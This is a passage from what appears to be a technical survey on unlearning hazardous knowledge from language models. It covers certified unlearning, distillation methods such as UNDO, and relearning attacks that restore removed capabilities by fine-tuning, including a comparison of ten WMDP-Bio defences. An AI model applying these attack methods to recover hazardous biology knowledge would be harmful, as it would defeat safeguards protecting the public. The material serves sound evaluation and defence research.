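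Under the definition, the observation can be the file of weights instead of text. A decision rule is then anything an attacker might do with the file, including fine-tuning it. The model that always refuses has a deficiency of 0 when the attacker sees only its answers. If its weights still encode the answer to the yes-or-no question, its deficiency can be as high as 0.5 for an attacker who has the weights.

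## Does closeness to a model that never learned survive fine-tuning?

If M and R have similar weights, in a sense that can be made precise, they also respond similarly to fine-tuning. They may respond very differently if only their outputs are similar, because an attacker fine-tunes the weights, and models with the same outputs can have very different weights.

### The data-processing inequality

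R is a draw from the random weights Θ_ref that training on D∖F produces, and M is a draw from the random weights Θ′ that unlearning produces. Suppose the two distributions are (ε, δ)-close, so that Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_ref ∈ S] + δ for every set S of weights.

A relearning attack starts from a set of weights, makes some random choices r (such as the order of the training examples), and either recovers the capability or fails. For each r, let S_r be the set of weights from which the attack succeeds. Then

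Pr[attack succeeds on M] = average over r of Pr[Θ′ ∈ S_r]
≤ average over r of (e^ε · Pr[Θ_ref ∈ S_r] + δ)
= e^ε · Pr[attack succeeds on R] + δ.

The proof holds for an attacker with any level of skill or computing power, even one who trains on the forget set. It requires only that the attacker's random choices be independent of the developer's. The bound also covers recovery time, because "succeeds" can mean reaching a given score within t steps, for any t. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, if 2% of attacks on R succeed within 500 steps, then at most 2.3% of attacks on M do.

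Applying the same post-processing to two random objects cannot increase the divergence between them. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds for KL in either direction, total variation and max divergence. Fine-tuning is post-processing of the weights, so applying the same fine-tuning to both models cannot increase any of these divergences between their weight distributions.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights rather than post-processing its outputs, so closeness between two models' outputs may not survive it. A small invented model illustrates this. It stores a number k_i for each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, plus one weight g shared by all the questions, and answers question i correctly with probability σ(g · k_i), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In both M and R, g is 0. Every k_i is 10 in M, while each k_i in R is a small random number, equally likely to be positive or negative.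 Both models answer every question correctly with probability 1/2, so the KL divergence in each direction, total variation and Le Cam deficiency are all zero.

An attacker then takes one training step on a single question and its answer, with a learning rate of 0.1. In M, g rises to 0.5, and the model answers all 1,000 questions correctly with probability 99.3%. In R, g barely moves, and the model still guesses on the other 999 questions. No divergence between the two models' outputs could have predicted this difference.

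A bound on outputs does cover one kind of training, in which an attacker who can only send prompts trains a separate model on M's answers. This training is post-processing of M's outputs, so the bounds for repeated sampling apply.

### How noise produces a guarantee

Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that the weights after unlearning are (ε, δ)-close in distribution to those of a retrained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the version with δ = 0, which limits the max divergence between the two weight distributions in both directions.

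They also explain why a small distance between the weights is not enough. In a linear model where every training example has its own input feature, the usual penalty on large weights means that a feature's weight is nonzero only if its example was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, where the weight is 0, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there.

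Noise hides such leftovers. Suppose a developer can prove that the unlearned weights are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones. The developer adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, and compares the result with a retrained model that has received the same noise. If the noise is much larger than Δ, the two distributions overlap almost completely. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use the standard formula for the standard deviation of the noise:

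σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, σ is 8.7 times Δ.

The hard part is proving a small Δ without retraining. Guo and colleagues do this for linear models with a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing an example moves the lowest point, and a Newton step estimates where it has gone:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g

Here w* is the trained model, g is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For squared-error loss the estimate is exact, so no noise is needed. For other losses, such as logistic loss, the estimate is slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal the removed example. Guo and colleagues mask the error by adding a random linear term to the loss before training, which shifts the loss's lowest point by a random amount. They prove a bound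 on the size of the error, which determines how much randomness they need.

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines a method's deletion capacity as the number of examples it can delete while keeping the model's average test loss within 0.01 of the best possible. One way to unlearn is to train with differential privacy from the start, which limits the influence of any small group of examples on the weights. With n training examples and d weights, this guarantees a capacity of about n/√d. The paper's own method uses the particular examples to be deleted and reaches about n/d^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10,000, these capacities are n/100 and n/10. Both results assume a convex loss.

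Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise at every step of training instead of once. They measure closeness by the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln( average over Q of (P/Q)^α ),

which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and max divergence as α grows. With enough noisy steps, the distribution of the weights settles into one that depends only on the dataset. To unlearn, the developer deletes the examples and continues the same noisy training, and the weights drift towards the distribution for the smaller dataset. After K steps the divergence is at most

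ε₀ · exp(−(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(K−1))/α),

where ε₀ is the divergence at the start and the c's are positive numbers that depend on the problem. If each c/α is 0.01, then 500 steps reduce the divergence by a factor of about 150. ε₀ also shrinks as 1/n² when the dataset grows, so unlearning takes fewer steps than training from scratch.

### How far certified unlearning reaches

The loss of a neural network is not convex and has many low points, so there is no single retrained model for a Newton step to aim for. A Newton step would also take a great deal of computation, because the Hessian of a model with d weights has d² entries, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion weights. The proof by Chien and colleagues covers non-convex losses if they are smooth and the weight distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. But some of the constants in the proof are unknown or very loose in that case, so Chien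 and colleagues tested the method only on logistic regression.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) removes the need for a convex or smooth loss. The developer fine-tunes the model on the retained data with added noise. Since this fine-tuning never uses the forget set, it is post-processing in the sense of the data-processing inequality, so it cannot move the distributions of the unlearned and retrained weights further apart. The noise brings them closer together, but the method lowers the model's accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reduces this drop by adding the noise to one block of weights at a time, with the same guarantee. According to that paper, certified methods still scale poorly to very large models.

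The formula for the noise suggests why. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that the average distance between the noisy model and the retrained one is at most √(Δ² + σ²d). For σ = 8.7Δ and d = 7 billion weights, this bound is about 730,000Δ. The figure may exaggerate the damage, since much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect the outputs, but Δ must still be extremely small for the model to stay useful. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal guarantees "remain elusive" for networks of this size. A second survey, *SoK* (2026), gives a more hopeful assessment of noisy fine-tuning but also treats non-convex losses as a key barrier.

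Hazardous knowledge raises further difficulties that most privacy requests don't. Certified methods need an exact list of the examples to remove, which nobody has for virology. The list would also be long, judging by how much text O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed. Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound on the error from removing m examples at once grows as m², so it is about a million times larger for 1,000 examples than for one.

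Guo and colleagues did get good results with large networks, but only by leaving the networks unchanged during removal. They trained a linear classifier on features from an image network that others had trained on public data, and then certified removals from the classifier. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the classifier could support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for training. When they had no public network, they trained one with differential privacy. At ε of about 0.1, adding a classifier that supports removals gave 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network. This design doesn't transfer to hazardous capabilities, because the hazardous knowledge would be in the large network, which the removals don't change.

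Someone who wants to remove a hazardous capability from a model that another company trained also lacks the training data. Basaran and colleagues use similar data instead, and add more noise when the total variation distance between the two datasets is larger. In practice they have to estimate that distance, which weakens the guarantee, and their proof assumes a strongly convex loss.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the usual definition is too strict because it protects against an attacker who has all the remaining training data and can repeat the training, which they consider unrealistic. They accept a model that looks as if the developer had trained it on some subset of the data, chosen before anyone knew what would have to be deleted, minus the deleted examples. This objection seems less relevant to language models, whose training text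 is largely public, but the looser reference would suit a safety certificate well. The certificate uses R as a standard of incapacity, so R must lack the capability but need not have been trained on all the remaining data. So far, they have efficient algorithms for classification but not for language models.

### What the guarantee means for one released model

An (ε, δ) guarantee on weights describes a procedure, as a defect rate describes a factory. It limits how often the procedure produces a model from which an attack can recover the capability. It doesn't establish whether a given attack can recover the capability from the particular model M that a developer has released.

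To check the guarantee, an evaluator needs the proof and records showing that the developer followed the procedure, including adding the random noise. Examining the weight file can't establish it, because two runs of the same training with different seeds give weights that differ almost everywhere, even though both sets are drawn from the same distribution. Reordering the neurons in a layer also changes the file without changing the model's behavior.

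The parameter δ is less of a problem here than it was for outputs, where it added up over repeated samples. Released weights are drawn only once, and all attackers work from the same draw. Their combined attempts are post-processing of that draw, so the chance that any of them succeeds on M is at most e^ε times the chance that any of them would have succeeded on R, plus δ. But the failure that δ permits can be total. A procedure that releases the original model unchanged once in 10,000 times can still satisfy the definition with δ = 0.0001.

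### Training order and retrain equivalence

The methods that developers use on language models take less compute and add no calibrated noise. Many of them aim for retrain equivalence, in which the unlearned model makes nearly the same predictions as a retrained one. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that "local" methods, a large class that uses only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reliably reach even this weaker goal.

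The problem is that developers train language models in stages, and the final weights depend on the order of the stages. Yu and colleagues analyse linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another trains on B and then on A. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. Let v_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Since the gradient is linear in the weights, the forgotten answers cancel out of the difference, leaving

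v_t = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)^t · v₀,

where X holds the inputs of the k examples to forget and η is the step size. Every step multiplies the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget set by a factor greater than 1. If the factor is 1.05, the squared difference in that part grows about 17,000-fold in 100 steps. The two models' predictions on test data therefore move apart exponentially, and at most one of them can stay close to any single retrained model. Using a different retrained model for each order doesn't help for long, because those two models stay a fixed distance apart.

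The theorem alone wouldn't worry a careful developer much, because gradient ascent on a squared error never converges and everyone who uses it stops early. The experiments therefore use short unlearning runs. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one of which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. They varied only that dataset's position in the training order, then made every model unlearn it for one pass. The table shows how much the average log probability of the refusals fell in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A larger number means faster forgetting.

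| Position of the refusal dataset | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 1.79 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 1.65 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 1.73 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the models forgot most slowly when they had learned the refusals last. The damage to other skills also depended on the order. The loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points.

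These experiments included no retrained model, so they show that the unlearned models differ from one another but don't measure how far any of them is from R. The result also doesn't apply to methods that use retained data, such as RMU, or to certified methods. Hazardous text is also probably scattered through pretraining rather than concentrated in one late stage. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a recipe that brought one model close to R will do the same for a model with a different training history, so each released model needs its own test.

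### Matching the outputs of an oracle

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model does match R's outputs. They trained R, which they call the oracle, and then trained the original model to imitate it directly. A real developer would not be in this position, because anyone who has R could release it instead.

They ran the experiment in two settings. In the first, the capability to remove was Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, half English web text and half Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the 1 billion English tokens. In the second setting, the capability was multiplication and division. The models had 300 million parameters and trained on about 100 million tokens of English text mixed with arithmetic problems. The original's problems covered all four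 operations, and the oracle's covered only addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues then trained two student models to reproduce the oracle's probabilities for every next token, using forward KL as the loss. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The training text covered both the abilities to keep and those to remove, so the students also learned to match the oracle's poor predictions on Korean text. In the Korean setting, training took a full pass over the original model's training text. The divergence approached zero for both students.

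Finally, they attacked all three models by fine-tuning them for 500 steps on the forgotten material. The Korean attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's training data. The arithmetic attack used about 2 million tokens, a quarter of them multiplication and division problems and the rest English. They repeated each attack with ten learning rates, measured the results every five steps, and kept the best of the ten scores each time, as a determined attacker would.

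The student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the oracle in both settings and at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights relearned at close to the oracle's speed. Both students were trained on the same text with the same loss and gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Even a full pass of training on the oracle's outputs left much of the original model's Korean ability in the first student's weights.

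This is the strongest evidence against certifying a model with published weights by how closely its outputs match R's. The models are small, and a language is a much broader skill than anything in WMDP, but neither seems likely to reverse the result. A more interesting objection is that the divergence only approached zero, and forward KL could have missed it if the student gave correct Korean words a slightly higher probability than R did. Reverse KL on the same text would have been a stricter check and might have detected this. But it could not have detected the invented model with the shared weight, because that model's outputs match R's exactly.

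### Distilling into a fresh model

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. It might also be a way to remove a capability, judging by the student that started from random weights. In the method Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distils the result into a new model with random starting weights, and releases only the new one.

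The data-processing inequality helps explain why this works. The new model's weights depend on the old model only through the old model's outputs on the distillation text, so distillation is post-processing of outputs, even though a relearning attack is not. If the old model's outputs on that text were identical to R's, the new model would have the same weight distribution as a student of R, and every relearning attack would be equally likely to succeed on both.

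The guarantee weakens quickly when the outputs are only close. If the student learned from N tokens sampled from the old model, and each token's distribution were within a total variation distance τ of R's, the distribution of the student's weights would be within Nτ of that of R's student. With a billion tokens, τ would have to be far below one in a billion for this bound to be informative. Lee and colleagues train on the full list of probabilities instead of samples, which conveys even more about the teacher. So the bound is no use in practice, and the case for distillation rests on experiments.

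They tested three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the material to be forgotten. In both settings, the distilled models relearned more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some relearned almost as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. RMU had the weakest result, on arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. A teacher that still shows some of the capability can pass it on to its student.

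This approach mostly saves labelling. The developer needs to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as examples of what the model should lose or keep, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Lee and colleagues trained each distilled model for as many steps as the original had received in pretraining, so this version saves little or no computing.

### UNDO

To reduce the computing cost, Lee and colleagues damage the old weights instead of discarding them. The method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts with an unlearned model and replaces its weights θ by

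(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The number α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher, and distillation continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has been through the pretraining data once.

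More heavily damaged models were more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with damage, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to help meaningfully. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining text for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

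UNDO's noise differs from the noise in certified unlearning, where a proof ties the amount of noise to the distance from the retrained model. In UNDO, the scale of the noise hardly mattered. The method also worked with β = 0, when the first step only shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Shrinking destroys no information, since anyone with the shrunken weights could scale them back up. The resistance must then come from the long distillation that follows, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold against untried attacks.

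The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015% of the number used in pretraining. The table shows how well the model recovered on MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25.

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
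| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The setting they used to compare methods on the small models, α = 0.6, left Gemma with no measurable general knowledge. They therefore used α = 0.25, which slowed relearning in every WMDP test. But after accounting for lost general ability, UNDO was about as good as existing methods, whereas it had been clearly better on Korean and arithmetic. They attribute this to the short distillation and expect a company with its own pretraining data to do better. That is plausible, because at α = 0.6 the small models needed at least a fifth of their pretraining text. A fifth of Gemma's would be 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used.

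### When the reference relearns quickly

All these guarantees and experiments, like the data-processing inequality, compare M with R. In the best case, ε = δ = 0, M would relearn the capability exactly as fast as R learns it. Closeness to R therefore doesn't protect against fine-tuning if R learns quickly.

In the arithmetic experiment, even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division within the 500 steps of the attack. Before the attack, it had not been trained on either operation, but it could already read numbers and add them, and the attacker supplied examples of both operations. A candidate certified as perfectly close to this oracle would do just as well after the same attack.

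The inequality also tells us little when attacks on R often succeed. For ε = 0.5, the bound on the success rate of attacks on M reaches 100% once the rate for R is 61%. A smaller ε doesn't help, because M would still be as easy to attack as R.

A developer can make R harder to teach by widening the forget set, so that R also lacks the related knowledge that makes the hazardous part easy to learn. In the arithmetic example, that would mean removing addition as well, and in biology it could mean removing parts of ordinary virology, which would make the model less useful to legitimate users. The developer also has to measure R's recovery time under the same attack, since models trained on filtered data can relearn too. Certified unlearning avoids the expense of training R, but a developer who never trains R can't measure its recovery time.

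## How fast do models relearn what was removed?

Recovery time is the number of training steps a relearning attack needs to restore a capability to a stated level. Evaluators measure it by carrying out the attack, whereas they use a divergence to predict what an attacker could do with a model. Recovery time is therefore the most direct of the five measures, but also the one that depends most on how hard the evaluator tries.

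Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an exact definition. Let θ be the released weights, θ_t the weights after t steps of an attack A, and L the average loss on the attack data. For a threshold ε,

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected value of L(θ_t) is at most ε.

The expectation is over the attack's random choices, and τ is infinite if the loss never gets that low. Many experiments use accuracy on test questions instead of loss, with a minimum score as the threshold. They also stop after T steps. If a model hasn't reached the threshold by then, the evaluator knows only that its recovery time is longer than T.

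A recovery time therefore can't be interpreted without five details: the attack data, the weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) with its settings, the budget, and the threshold. The optimiser's settings alone can make a large difference. In one comparison, the same RMU model recovers in 23 steps at one learning rate and hasn't recovered after 510 steps at another.

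Each protocol A describes one attacker. To certify a model against many attackers, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use the shortest recovery time over a family of attacks. A certificate needs a lower limit on this time, but each attack an evaluator tries gives an upper limit. Trying more attacks can only shorten the measured recovery time.

### Restored or taught again?

Relearning time is an old measure in unlearning research. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, list earlier uses, starting with Golatkar and colleagues' 2020 work on image networks. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues applied it to a language model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. The reasoning was that a few steps of training can restore hidden knowledge but can't teach it from nothing. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knew how many steps should count as few.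 If a model recovered the knowledge in 200 steps, it could still have been in the weights, or the training could have taught it again.

The attack data can also contain the answers. Lynch and colleagues retrained their model on the first three Harry Potter books, and Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that these books directly answer some of the test questions.

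Running the same attack on R provides the missing baseline. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training images. After unlearning, these classifiers scored roughly 50% on the forgotten images, the same as a classifier retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned all of them on the retained images only. The unlearned classifiers rose to nearly 100% on the forgotten images, across a wide variety of unlearning methods, while the retrained one stayed at 50%. Since the retained images couldn't teach the forgotten ones, the unlearned classifiers must still have held that information in their weights, even though their accuracy before the attack didn't show it.

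### Testing on facts that the attacker doesn't have

Few developers have an R for hazardous biology, but Deeb and Roger's test doesn't need one. It counts a fact as removed if changing the answer would not have predictably changed the weights. This means the unlearned weights U(θ) give no information about the answer Y, so the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. When R contains no information about Y and the attacker has the weight file, this condition is equivalent to a Le Cam deficiency of zero.

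Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so evaluators estimate it with an attack. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The evaluator splits the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any facts in V that the model recovers must still have been in its weights.

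Deeb and Roger ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. One set of facts gave the years of twentieth-century events. Others came from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without questions that overlap. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure is

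recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after the attack) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same attack).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, the attack recovered much of what the model had supposedly forgotten about the years.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the failure, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still there by either calculation.

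Unlearning did much better on random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. To check that the birthdays were independent, they ran the attack on a model that had never seen them, and the attack reached only 31.2%. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, overstate how well unlearning works on real hazards. Researchers who test removal methods with invented facts should therefore mix those facts into the pretraining data.

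A test for hidden knowledge should also find knowledge that was hidden on purpose. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring T might not restore V. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because nobody can divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

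### Benign relearning

The attack data doesn't need to contain hazardous facts. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned the hazardous material in WMDP and fine-tuned them on general background text based on public articles, after checking that the text didn't directly answer any test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. For a model that had unlearned the material through gradient ascent, fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

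That rise probably overstates how much knowledge came back, because the score depends on how relevant and useful an answer seems. The unlearned model had been producing broken text, so some of the improvement could come from restored fluency, which a model that never learned the material would also have. The choice of measure also mattered for RMU, where the targeted knowledge came back easily on multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get the model to complete sentences about it.

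In a simpler experiment, they showed how this kind of recovery can happen. They had a model memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then made it unlearn the lists. When they fine-tuned it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off at "Anthony", the model began to produce "Mark" again, although the new training data did not contain that word. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the model's association between them.

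| Length of the attack | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The figures are the share of outputs that contained the pair. Text unrelated to the names had little effect, with gibberish bringing the pair back in 9% of outputs. Facts repeated in the original training tend to come back sooner, so an average recovery time can hide large differences between facts.

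*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sharing a topic with the forget set plays only a limited role in how well harmless text restores removed knowledge. Shared sentence structure matters more, and varying the forget set's sentence structure reduced benign relearning. This suggests that an evaluator who picks harmless attack data by subject alone may miss the most effective texts.

Benign relearning also means that a capability can return by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own medical documents could restore knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

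### Ten defences on WMDP-Bio

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked ten published defences in the same way. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions, tested it on 255 others, and stopped when it passed 60% or had trained for 510 steps. They used five learning rates and three random seeds.

Five of the defences are new here. ELM erases a concept from a model. RR is a form of circuit breaking. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. NPO-SAM adds a term to NPO that favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference. The last row is O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. The table gives the final score in brackets for any model that didn't reach 60%.

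| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Steps to 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 (56%) | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | over 510 (50%) | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 (47%) | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 (51%) | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 (44%) | 50 |
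| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | over 510 (46%) | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 (31%) | 66 |
| Strongly filtered | 40.8% | not reported | 126 |

Seven of the nine defences applied after pretraining look durable at the lowest learning rate, but all nine fail within 66 steps at the highest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly could undo unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They also found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites Łucki and colleagues, who concluded that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety training and mostly obscures knowledge.

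The 60% threshold makes the table harder to interpret. The Llama model with no unlearning starts at 48.2%, so even it has to learn something new to pass, which takes 10 steps at the highest learning rate. RMU therefore adds about 13 steps to the attack. The test questions are also less independent of the attack data than Deeb and Roger's facts, so some of the apparent recovery may be new learning. Deeb and Roger had to remove overlapping questions from WMDP before using it.

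The filtered model is the closest to an R in the table. It reached 60% in 126 steps, which is probably about how long this attack takes on a model that has never learned the material. Perfect removal would then probably give a recovery time of around 126 steps, and a developer who promises a longer one would have to do something other than remove knowledge. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is smaller than the Llama models and was trained differently.

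The filtered model may also have passed 60% without learning much biology. Suppose the attack taught it only to answer O'Brien and colleagues' 405 guessable questions correctly. If its accuracy on the robust questions stayed at 34.7%, it would score 55% overall, and it would need only 41% on the robust questions to reach 60%. Models can easily pick up such shortcuts from training on multiple-choice questions, so researchers who run an attack like this one should report scores on the guessable and robust questions separately.

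### Filtered pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues originally tested the filtered models with a different attack, fine-tuning them on the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They measured accuracy on the robust questions, and also with no answer options shown. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas earlier defences applied after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon defeated circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

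The figures of 10,000 steps and 126 steps don't contradict each other, because they come from different attacks and different tests. The longer attack used scientific papers, with about 30,000 tokens per step. The shorter one used questions like those in the test, with a handful of short questions per step. Tokens or computing time would be better units than steps for comparing results across papers.

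O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good attack data is the more serious obstacle, since even WMDP's proxy material was expensive to produce and hazardous material would be harder to get. On that view, a certificate's budget should limit the attacker's data as well as the number of steps. The 126-step attack used about 750 questions. At WMDP's average cost of roughly $55 a question, writing them from scratch would cost about $40,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

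The test with research abstracts showed that filtering doesn't help when the attacker supplies the missing information. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But every model failed when the attacker both fine-tuned it and put the abstract in the prompt. A recovery time measured without such documents overestimates how long an attacker who can search the literature would need.

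The models were small and had no instruction training, so a larger model may not be as hard to teach. Missing knowledge also may not explain all of the resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that rescaling some of the weights, which leaves a model's outputs unchanged, can erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one.

Another approach confines hazardous knowledge to one part of the network during training, which should make it easier to remove. Shilov and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues left it out of their comparison because there was no public model to attack.

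### How weak attacks make a defence look strong

Researchers who develop a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and this has led to some overconfident claims. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to withstand the tests in that paper. TAR looks excellent at the lowest learning rate in the table, where its score barely moved in 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it as a baseline because it is delicate and takes a lot of computing. They also cite earlier tests in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency.

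*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, discloses more of its method's weaknesses. Its appendix describes a stronger attack, omitted from the main results, that defeats the method. It also reports that the outcome depends on the random seed, since the defence withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass of the same attack with another. When Deeb and Roger attacked a RepNoise model with a wide range of learning rates, they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

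*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Qi and colleagues' argument that common tests overestimate durable defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length and training algorithm, and that little infrastructure exists for testing these variations. It names gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

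An attack that recovers nothing from any model is uninformative. In the TOFU experiments in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), attacks with one optimiser left every unlearned model and the retrained reference at their pre-attack scores. Taken alone, that result would suggest that all the methods work perfectly. Another optimiser was no more useful because it ruined every model's general ability. The ranking of the methods was also less stable under weaker attacks.

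Evaluators can guard against this by also attacking a model that they know still has the knowledge, such as one that merely refuses to answer. If the attack can't restore the capability in that model, it is too weak to test any other. R is the opposite control, because a capability that appears as quickly in R must have come from the attack data.

Tuning the attack also helps. *RepSelect* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, adjusted the learning rate until relearning levelled off within ten passes through the data, then reported the worst result from any pass. It also tested an attack designed around how the defence works, which was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning. Such an attack is worth trying, but it doesn't replace a well-tuned standard one.

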